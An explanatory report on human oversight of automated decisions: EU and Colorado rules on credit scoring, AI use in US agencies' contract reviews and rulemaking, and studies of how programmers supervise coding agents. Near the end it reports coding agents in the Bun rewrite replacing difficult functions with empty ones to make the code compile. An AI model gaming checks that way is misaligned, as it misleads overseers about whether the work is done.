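As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the same score might not have counted as a decision. The court gave no figure for how often lenders must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". The case took more than five years, from OQ's complaint in October 2018 to the CJEU's ruling in December 2023, by which time SCHUFA said it had already erased her score.

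### One refused loan under both laws

Marta, who lives in the EU, applies for a bank loan of €8,000 to replace her car. A credit agency gives her a score of 31 out of 100 because it has confused her with a woman of the same name who left a phone bill unpaid. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 40 unless a clerk objects. The clerk sees the score but not the data behind it, and signs the refusal after 90 seconds.

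If the bank's clerks approved only 8 of the 1,000 applicants who scored below 40 last year, the agency's score is very probably a decision under the SCHUFA judgment, regardless of what the clerk signed. Marta can ask the agency how it reached the score, contest the result and have a person review it. She should also write to the bank, because the agency can correct her score but can't grant the loan. If the bank's own decision was automated, it owes her a human review even if automated scoring is necessary for a loan contract, as the bank may argue.

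The agency may claim trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did. In a February 2025 ruling on another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that a company can't simply refuse an explanation on this ground. The company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant can see.

Suppose instead that clerks at Marta's bank normally compare the score with payslips and bank statements, and that they approved 300 of the 1,000. Low scores then would not lead almost automatically to refusal, so the agency's score may not be a decision. Marta can still argue that her own clerk contributed nothing. European data protection authorities advise that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Marta's clerk signed after 90 seconds, having seen only the score. But Marta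 would have to prove this from the bank's records, and the bank's generally good practice would weaken her case.

A clerk's signature isn't enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the clerk can't change the result, has only the automated score to work from, or works in an office that almost never departs from the score.

A clerk's signature matters less under the AI Act, because the act lists programs that assess whether people can repay loans as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Adding a clerk would therefore not seem to free the bank from the act's duties. The bank would have to give her the training and authority to oversee the program, and tell Marta that it had used the program.

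The European Commission's *Article 86* would also give Marta the right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of most listed high-risk systems, even if a person had a real part in making them, so it would help Marta at the bank that approved 300 people. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European federation of consumer groups BEUC, argues that people can't challenge a wrong decision without knowing why the company made it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects the right to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not give the same right, so it is mainly useful for decisions that people and machines make together.

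It is unclear whether Marta can use Article 86 yet. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, though not the article itself. The bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI were due to begin. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

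For some systems the delay could be permanent. The rules will not cover a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the same model. The act always exempted existing systems, but the Omnibus gives providers 16 more months to put systems on the market and qualify for the exemption. If Marta's bank bought its program in November 2027 and the design stayed the same, Article 14 would still not apply to it in 2035. Retraining the program on new data might count as a significant change, and the bank and its regulator could easily disagree about that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

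The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force, which required providers and deployers to ensure that staff who used AI knew enough about it. They now have to "take measures to support" this knowledge, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Until Article 26 applies, this makes it harder to require that the clerk be competent.

The EU's official reason for postponing the high-risk rules is that the preparations were late. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the act's general requirements into technical standards, but they missed their deadline of August 2025. The standards are voluntary, though a provider that follows them can presume it complies with the law. Governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

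The lack of European standards explains the delay to some duties better than others. A software company may well need to know how regulators will measure its program's accuracy. A bank does not need a standard to choose a trained clerk and let her overrule a score, yet the Omnibus postponed that duty too. The bank could answer that Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions for oversight, which may be incomplete until the standards exist. That would justify some delay in settling the details, but not in giving the clerk authority.

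Others had pressed for a delay before the Commission proposed one on 19 November 2025. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause because he found the rules confusing and the standards were missing. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. The American government objected to European technology regulation more broadly. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

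The evidence that any of them caused the delay is mostly circumstantial. The companies asked for two years and got 16 months for the listed uses, but the missing standards would have caused trouble even without lobbying. The case for American influence is weaker, because Vance's complaint was not about this deadline. Member states' written comments, released by the Council of the European Union, show that Belgium supported a Spanish proposal to ban another kind of AI system but did not want it to hold up the Omnibus. This suggests that Belgium wanted the Omnibus passed quickly, but it doesn't show who had persuaded it.

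AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes a separate exemption for machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, but a wiki entry is weak evidence, and the exemption does not affect loans. The Commission's original proposal gives a better clue about motives. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), it would have made the delay conditional, so the duties could have started sooner if the standards were ready. The final law has fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but those dates apply even if the standards are ready early, which would remove the official reason for the delay.

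### Colorado's first law

Colorado's 2024 act defined a "consequential decision" as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether someone gets a service or opportunity, or on its cost or terms. It listed education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services, but not arrests or prison sentences.

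If an AI system was a substantial factor in a decision that went against someone, the organisation using it had to tell them the main reasons, let them correct wrong personal data, and let them appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The organisation could deny an appeal that was not in the person's best interest, for instance because the delay might endanger their life.

Nobody ever used these rights because the original act never took effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. They spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it before passing a replacement on 9 May, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

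On 11 December 2025 Trump had added to the pressure by signing an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. The order cited Colorado's rule against algorithmic discrimination as an example. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

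A lawsuit in federal court also challenged the original act. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce it during the summer. A challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI was still pending in May and could delay the new law too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

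Federal pressure probably explains only part of Colorado's decision to change the act. Legislators had been trying to change it since 2024 and had postponed it months before Trump's order. Polis had also publicly supported a Republican attempt in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years, according to EPIC, an American privacy group that wants stronger rules. The order and the lawsuit probably strengthened the act's opponents and hurried the legislature. Unlike the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, the change went through an elected legislature, with broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

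### The old and new wording on human review

The new law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Part of an appeal, if technically feasible | "Meaningful human review" and reconsideration, in some cases |
| Explanation | Main reasons for an adverse decision | Explanation after an adverse decision |
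| Correction | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty |
| Impact assessments | Required | Largely replaced by notices and individual rights |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Status in early December 2026 | Repealed before it took effect | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

The new wording improves on the old act in one respect, because it requires review to be "meaningful." The old act did not specify what a review had to involve, so a lender could have met the duty by having a person look at the refusal. The new word gives an applicant grounds to object if the reviewer signs off after 90 seconds. But Green found that many policies on human oversight use the word without defining it, and it will help applicants only if someone enforces a demanding reading of it. The attorney general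 has to make rules before the law takes effect, and these may settle how much a reviewer must do.

The new right is also limited. EPIC complains that many industries and organisations likely to use such technology are exempt, and that people cannot sue a company that violates their rights. The 2024 act also barred private lawsuits.

### Was the 2024 act too vague and too costly?

Critics of the 2024 act said it would impose significant costs on companies with employees or customers in Colorado. Many in the technology industry predicted that companies would avoid the state, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The duty to take "reasonable care" against discrimination was also open to interpretation. A small landlord who bought a tenant-screening program could not easily test it for bias, or know how much testing would satisfy the attorney general. Even Robert Rodriguez,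 the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both laws, told CBS News that his first attempt "was pretty aggressive".

The predictions about cost remain untested because the act never took effect. The complaint about vagueness is partly right, but courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care to doctors and drivers, and officials could have issued guidance on what companies should test. The new law also has vague terms, including "materially influence" and "meaningful".

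The stronger reply from supporters of the old duties is that individual rights can't reveal discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants from one district and 450 of 1,000 from another, although the two groups repay their loans equally well. Everyone refused in the second district receives a truthful explanation, such as a short credit history. A conscientious reviewer who checks one file at a time finds that each refusal follows the rules. The problem appears only when someone compares the groups, which the lender has the data to do. The old act would have required the lender to make that comparison. The new act drops the duty to prevent such discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

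The critics had good reason to want simpler rules for small companies, but simplifying those rules did not require removing the duty for large lenders. Human review of a refusal can correct a mistake about one person, but it is a poor substitute for checking the rule that produced thousands of refusals.

### What a refused applicant can demand in December 2026

On 15 December, Ruth, in Denver, receives the same mistaken refusal as Marta. Colorado's old act is gone, and the new one covers only decisions made on or after 1 January. She can use older federal credit laws, which require the lender to give specific reasons and the credit agency to investigate errors in her file. If the agency removes the other woman's phone bill, Ruth can apply again. But those laws don't entitle her to have a person reconsider the refusal.

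The 2024 act would have given Ruth an appeal, so its supporters can fairly say that she lost something when it was repealed. The impact assessments that critics objected to would not have corrected her file, but the legislature could have kept the appeal in force while simplifying the rest. If Ruth applies again in January and the lender refuses her again, she may be able to demand a meaningful human review, provided the lawsuit has not delayed the new law and her lender is not exempt.

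Besides Article 22, Marta may be able to use a new EU directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. It gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing of personal data, even if a clerk also took part. The lender must explain the assessment, hear her side and review the decision if she asks. If her country has adopted the directive into national law, she no longer has to prove how often the clerks depart from the score.

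This protection covers only credit. If a similar program had rejected Marta for a job, she would have to rely on Article 22 and show that no person had really decided. The employer could produce a signature, and she would need the employer's records to prove how little work the signer had done.

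## Contract reviews and rule drafting with AI in American government offices

In 2025 and 2026, two American departments used language models to help with decisions such as which hospital contracts to cancel or what a pipeline safety rule should require, while their political leaders were demanding that they work quickly. Such decisions affect people indirectly, and those people may never learn that software played a part.

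### A script for cancelling contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and pays contractors for services ranging from medical research to internet connections. In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk. He finished the first version of a contract-review script on his second day, using AI to write some of the code. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, obtained the script and its results and showed them to half a dozen experts, who all considered the script flawed.

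The script gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract and prompted it to extract details such as the total value. It then prompted the model to decide from the same text whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. His instructions spared "direct patient care" and targeted "soft services", diversity programmes and work that VA staff could do themselves. According to ProPublica's analysis, the instructions left important terms undefined and gave the model no information about how the VA works. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

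The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by price would have noticed the repeated figure, and the correct values were available in public databases.

The model's judgments about need were no better. It marked contracts for internet service because they were "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It also marked a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, because it found no information in any field and so nothing to show that the contract involved essential care. It listed more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could take over the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze and planned to cut around 80,000 jobs.

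Lavingia and his colleagues refined the instructions after mistakes, but ProPublica found that the changes only addressed contracts the model had failed to mark, not those it had marked wrongly.

### What happened to the list

The script marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica reports that by June 2025 the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, while Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655. At least two dozen of the cancelled contracts were on the script's list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Even if all 655 had been on the list, they would make up less than a third of it, so officials were not automatically cancelling everything the script marked, though they may not have finished deciding.

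Staff sometimes had little time to defend a contract. One employee recalled getting a few hours, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. Both accounts concern contracts that DOGE picked before Lavingia arrived, so they show how the VA treated objections that spring but not how long staff had to review his list. The time limit may have mattered more than the character limit. The passage in the ceiling-lift contract that describes the lifts as critical safety devices is about 190 characters long and would have fit, but an employee first needed time to find and read the contract.

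Lavingia told ProPublica that mistakes were certainly made and that he would never advise anyone to "run my code and do what it says". He said VA staff had corrected the errors in contract values and that no contract was ended without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, described several levels of review by contracting experts and senior staff, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

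Lavingia also argued that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. The VA puts the number at 76,000, which at half an hour each would take 38,000 hours, or about 22 working days for 216 people. The department has nearly 500,000 employees and might have found 216 reviewers, although few of its employees would know enough about contracts. The deadline made the script attractive but not the only option.

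The official account of the review is hard to check because many VA employees could not see who made the final decisions. In June 2025, three members of Congress complained that the department had sent them incomplete and inaccurate lists of the cancelled contracts. Anyone could read the instructions given to the model, however, because Lavingia had put his script online with Musk's permission.

### Drafting regulations with Gemini

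A federal regulation can have wider effects than a cancelled contract because it can bind a whole industry. The Department of Transportation writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how Google's language model Gemini could draft such rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the presenter expected the model to do 80% to 90% of the work. He entered a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

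At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said the department didn't need perfect or even very good rules. According to the meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." He wanted a rule to go from idea to a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write a first version.

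Some employees objected that rule writers need to know the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that a mistake could kill people. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

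Supporters have a reasonable case, because complex rules can take years to finish and a delayed safety rule may also lead to deaths. If Gemini wrote the routine passages in a day, experts could spend the saved time on the evidence. As with military targeting software, the result depends on what managers do with that time, and this department's 30-day target suggests that it mainly wanted to finish sooner.

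In July 2026 the department's deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said it was using AI to make rulemaking "faster, more effective", according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026). He said AI could help staff review hundreds of grant applications and digest the tens of thousands of comments that complicated rules attract. ProPublica had reported in January that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

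A new AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results when staff use AI for a final action document. The policy does not specify how long the review should take or what evidence the employee must consult, and an office can request a waiver for a "compelling business reason". The policy's effective date is also unclear, because the published copy is headed 26 August but gives the effective date as "JULY XX, 2026".

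### Reasons, comments and courts

American law also gives the public and the courts a role in checking the quality of a department's rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally publish a proposal, let the public comment, respond to the comments, and explain the final rule. People affected by the rule can then challenge it in court. Judges must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

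These duties give outsiders some power over unelected officials. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues that an agency can't meet them by approving a model's output without review or by only proofreading it. He says officials must confirm independently that the reasoning is sound, which may take as much human judgment as writing an ordinary rule. He acknowledges that no court has tested this argument.

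A court could catch some signs that nobody had checked a draft, such as an invented study, a misread statute or a calculation that contradicts the agency's data. It would have much more trouble with a coherent draft that no official had weighed, because judges mostly assess the explanation and the documents behind it. They rarely ask what an official was thinking, and in 1941 the Supreme Court said that a cabinet secretary should not have had to testify about how he reached a decision. The Court does make exceptions, as in 2019, when it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because internal records showed it was contrived.

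A long, well-organised justification used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had studied the problem, because it took so much work to write. Now that a model can write one in 20 minutes, such a justification is much weaker evidence.

Suppose a proposed pipeline rule attracts 20,000 comments. Reading each for one minute would take about 333 hours, so a model sorts them by theme instead, and its summary lists 14,000 objections to the cost. One engineer wrote that the required valve cracks at −30°C, but the summary omits this because only one person mentioned it. An official who reads only the summary can approve a polished answer about cost without learning about the valve. The mistake will then remain in the rule unless someone sues and a judge notices that the agency never answered the engineer.

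Records of how staff used the model could show a court whether an official asked it to test the evidence or just to write reasons for a decision already made, and how much the official changed its output. But under the Transportation Department's policy, the system destroys prompts and outputs after seven days, and a lawsuit over a final rule may begin months after someone typed the prompt. Staff must move official records to a proper archive before the seven days are up, so the evidence survives only if they recognise it as a record and save it.

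Ascher suggests that Zerzan's remarks could help a challenger argue for disclosure. But the remarks describe a general attitude and would not prove that officials neglected the evidence for any particular rule.

### The White House memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets government-wide rules on AI. It issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April 2025, about two weeks after Lavingia wrote his script. In it, OMB tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI.

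AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, people's rights, their access to critical services, or health and safety. A system can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an official's signature doesn't automatically exempt it, though it might under a law that covers only fully automated decisions.

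For high-impact AI, agencies must:

- test the system before use and assess its likely effects, with an independent reviewer from inside the agency and a signature from whoever accepts the risk;
- monitor the system and train the people who operate it;
- ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

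Agencies that could not meet these requirements by 3 April 2026 had to stop using the system. The memorandum exempts limited pilot programmes, intelligence agencies and national security systems. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to grant waivers.

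Neither case in this section clearly falls under the rules. The memorandum presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis and decisions on benefits, but not cancelling contracts or drafting regulations. The general definition could still cover both, since ceiling lifts and pipeline rules affect safety. An agency that wanted to avoid the requirements could argue that its officials' judgment, not the software's output, was the principal basis for the decision, and the agency itself determines whether that is so.

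Agencies had mixed results in meeting the deadline. In April 2026, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described the responses of 28 agencies that FedScoop had contacted. The VA reported information on all the required practices for its 90 high-impact systems in use, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was not complete. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two systems.

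Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying their AI uses. The Energy Department reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact. That may well be correct for an assistant that drafts emails, but outsiders can't tell from the classification what staff use it for. Energy was also one of the few agencies with a waiver, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review.

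The departments of Transportation, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop. Seven months earlier, the U.S. Department of Transportation had written in its *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) that it "fully embraces" the memorandum's approach.

The inventories are mostly self-reported by agencies. A completed entry for "human oversight" does not show how many errors the overseers catch, and FedScoop found gaps even in entries that agencies described as compliant.

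### Tools that no one approved

The memorandum requires agencies to list their uses of AI every year, but they can list only the uses they know about. A rule writer might paste public comments into a chatbot on her own phone, check the summary quickly and copy it into an official file. Her agency would have no record of the prompt and no reason to question the summary.

The Transportation Department's policy allows staff to use only authorised AI. It also gives offices six months to report AI activities that began before the policy, which suggests that headquarters lacked a full list of them. The reporting duty may uncover forgotten projects, but an employee who has been using a forbidden chatbot has little reason to report it.

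Bradbury said in July that "80% of DOT people are now looking at the uses of AI". Washington Technology gives no sample size or question wording for the figure, and "looking at" could describe someone who uses Gemini daily or someone who attended one demonstration. The figure also does not measure the use of unapproved tools. A survey that did would have to ask staff anonymously whether they had recently put work material into a tool their agency had not authorised, and it would have to name the authorised tools, because many employees may not know which they are.

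A ban could even increase the share of AI use that is hidden if the approved tools are slow and the deadlines are short. An employee who must finish a draft in 30 days is under pressure from her superiors to hurry, but she chooses the tool alone. Managers can then take credit for the speed without knowing how she achieved it.

### Who decided

The staff in both departments had real expertise, which many reviewers lack. They had less certain control over time and the final decision.

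| Condition | Contract review at the VA | Rule drafting at Transportation |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Staff could consult full contracts; the script's list contained false values | Staff can consult the evidence and comments; a summary may replace them |
| Time | A few hours in one earlier case; unknown for the script's list | A 30-day target for the whole draft; no minimum for review |
| Competence | Strong among staff who managed the contracts; unknown for the final decision-makers | Strong among experienced rule writers, but many lawyers have left |
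| Power to stop | Staff could send objections up the chain; who decided was often unclear | Unknown whether a rule writer can reject a draft |
| Freedom to refuse | Doubtful, with mass job cuts planned | Unknown |

At the VA, software selected the contracts that employees had to defend. This gave it real power, because a listed contract could end if nobody objected in time. Lavingia and his colleagues decided that support services were expendable, and a model applied their view to thousands of pages, of which it was given only part. Describing the result as AI advice that officials then reviewed makes it easy to overlook these policy choices.

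Whether a person or the software decided a final cancellation depends on how the contract was reviewed. If an employee read the whole contract, corrected its value and concluded that the VA could do without it, she made the decision and the script had only flagged the contract for her. The software effectively made the decision when officials relied on the model's description and approved the cancellation after hearing no objection. The VA has not published the records that would show how many cancellations were of each kind.

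At the Transportation Department, whether a person makes the decision depends on what the official contributes before the model starts writing. If an official weighs the evidence and decides that pipelines need a particular valve, the decision is the official's, even if Gemini writes every sentence of the explanation. If the official supplies only a topic, as the presenter did in December, the model also determines what the rule requires. An employee who then corrects the grammar and signs the rule conceals that no person chose the requirement.

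## Programmers supervising coding agents

Coding is where researchers can best measure how people choose to give up step-by-step approval. Programmers' tools log the permissions they give to an AI agent, and their employers keep a history of every change to the code and who reviewed it. An official who signs an AI-written rule, by contrast, may leave no record of how closely she read it.

### What an approval prompt asks

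A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a programmer's files and run commands on her computer. If she tells it that an online shop refunds the wrong amount of tax, it searches the code, edits a file, runs the shop's tests, reads the error messages and edits the file again. It continues until the tests pass, it has a question for her, or she stops it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four such rounds, and each message from the user led to about ten actions.

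Claude Code originally required approval by default for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The programmer sees one action at a time, such as deleting a folder, and allows or refuses it. To judge the deletion, she would need to know what else uses the folder. Forty steps that are each harmless can also combine to cause an error, such as a wrong refund.

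### How often programmers refuse

Users accept 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

Even careful reviewers can have a high acceptance rate. If one command in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99%. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. This figure may overstate the problem, since programmers may take more care with their own code than testers take with a practice project, and Anthropic published it to justify replacing the prompts. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the result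 fits the laboratory research on automation bias.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a rejection may only mean the user wants a revision. Still, people who click through prompts evidently don't agree to everything.

Automated checks now approve many of the actions coding agents take. They became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users can change the setting, but those who never look at it have given up step-by-step approval because Anthropic chose a different default. One company can now make a change that used to require many users to decide separately.

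### Anthropic's study of autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervised agents before that change. The researchers used whole sessions from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude classified what the agents were doing and whether a person seemed to be involved.

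People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to watching for trouble.

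The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Users' reasons for interrupting support that more cautious view. In about 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in roughly 3% of turns. The study does not report how often the agent went wrong, so that rate could reflect excellent supervision, if the agent went wrong in 4% of turns, or poor supervision, if it went wrong in 20%.

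People also seemed less involved in harder tasks. Among the agents built by other companies, a person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic was studying its own product and gains when customers trust that product with more work. The study advises against laws requiring people to approve every action, and such laws would burden Claude Code. Outsiders cannot check the private data behind the advice. The approval and interruption rates are less open to bias than the conclusions because they record what users did, but they cover only one company over a few months.

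The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect who kept using the product. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start, while warier people may have used it less or stopped.

### When reviewers fall behind

Programmers in a team usually have a second check, because colleagues can comment on each proposed change before someone merges it into the shared code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their merged changes within a year by using AI. The average active developer wrote 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounts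 for only part of that increase. When He and colleagues controlled for everything else that affected the whole company in the same months, their main estimate was 1.46 times.

The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

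On these figures, there were 310 changes after the boom for every 100 before it. People commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they were doing more reviewing than before, but the number of changes without a human comment rose from about 61 to 245.

The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI. The rate for changes with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and that outsiders' changes got less scrutiny than core members'.

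When people do review agents' work, they seem to engage with it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the work of four out of five agents drew more comments on average than human work. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. So the main problem is the growing number of changes that nobody comments on.

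### What a flat revert rate can show

The company's coarse measures of quality changed little. The share of changes that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is fair, because developers would have been reverting the agents' changes if agents had often broken the product.

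A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence that review still works. To revert a change, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it. A team that reads less code may notice fewer faults, so worse review could even lower the rate. A security hole may go unnoticed for years. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change, which does not count as a revert. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than changes as a whole, although the researchers could not tell whether the fixes were to old code or new.

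The number of bad changes can also grow while the revert rate stays the same. If developers revert 2% of changes, a company that goes from 1,000 changes to 3,100 goes from 20 reverts to 62. The merge rate is even less informative, because a lenient reviewer merges more changes.

Another possible explanation is that the comments people stopped writing had seldom caught anything serious enough to revert. In that case the company lost little protection against faults, but its staff probably know the code less well, because colleagues also learn a program by reviewing it.

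### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that one engineer, running up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, finished the job in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account also advertises his employer's product.

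The agents translated about 48,700 lines of the original code a day. To read them in an eight-hour day, a person would have had to read 1.7 lines a second without a break. The translation also added more than a million new lines. Nobody could have read it all, and Sumner doesn't claim to have.

He talked with Claude for about three hours about how to translate common patterns, read over the resulting rules, and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt one another's work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused this. Later he told the agents to make the code compile, which means turning it into a program the computer can run. They replaced some difficult functions with empty ones, so he changed the instructions again. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite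 with AI?*, the agents spent about two days on the translation, and most of the remaining time went on getting it to work.

Bun already had about 60,000 automatic tests on Linux, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all platforms and he had confirmed that the agents had not skipped any. Other copies of Claude had reviewed the code, and he compared many passages with the original himself.

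The translation broke 19 things that he knew of by July, and his team has fixed them all. In one case, a step worked in the debugging version but was missing from the version for users. The new Bun also fixed 128 old bugs. The programmer Simon Willison found the new Bun inside a copy of Claude Code, which he takes as a sign that it runs on millions of devices (Willison, 2026).

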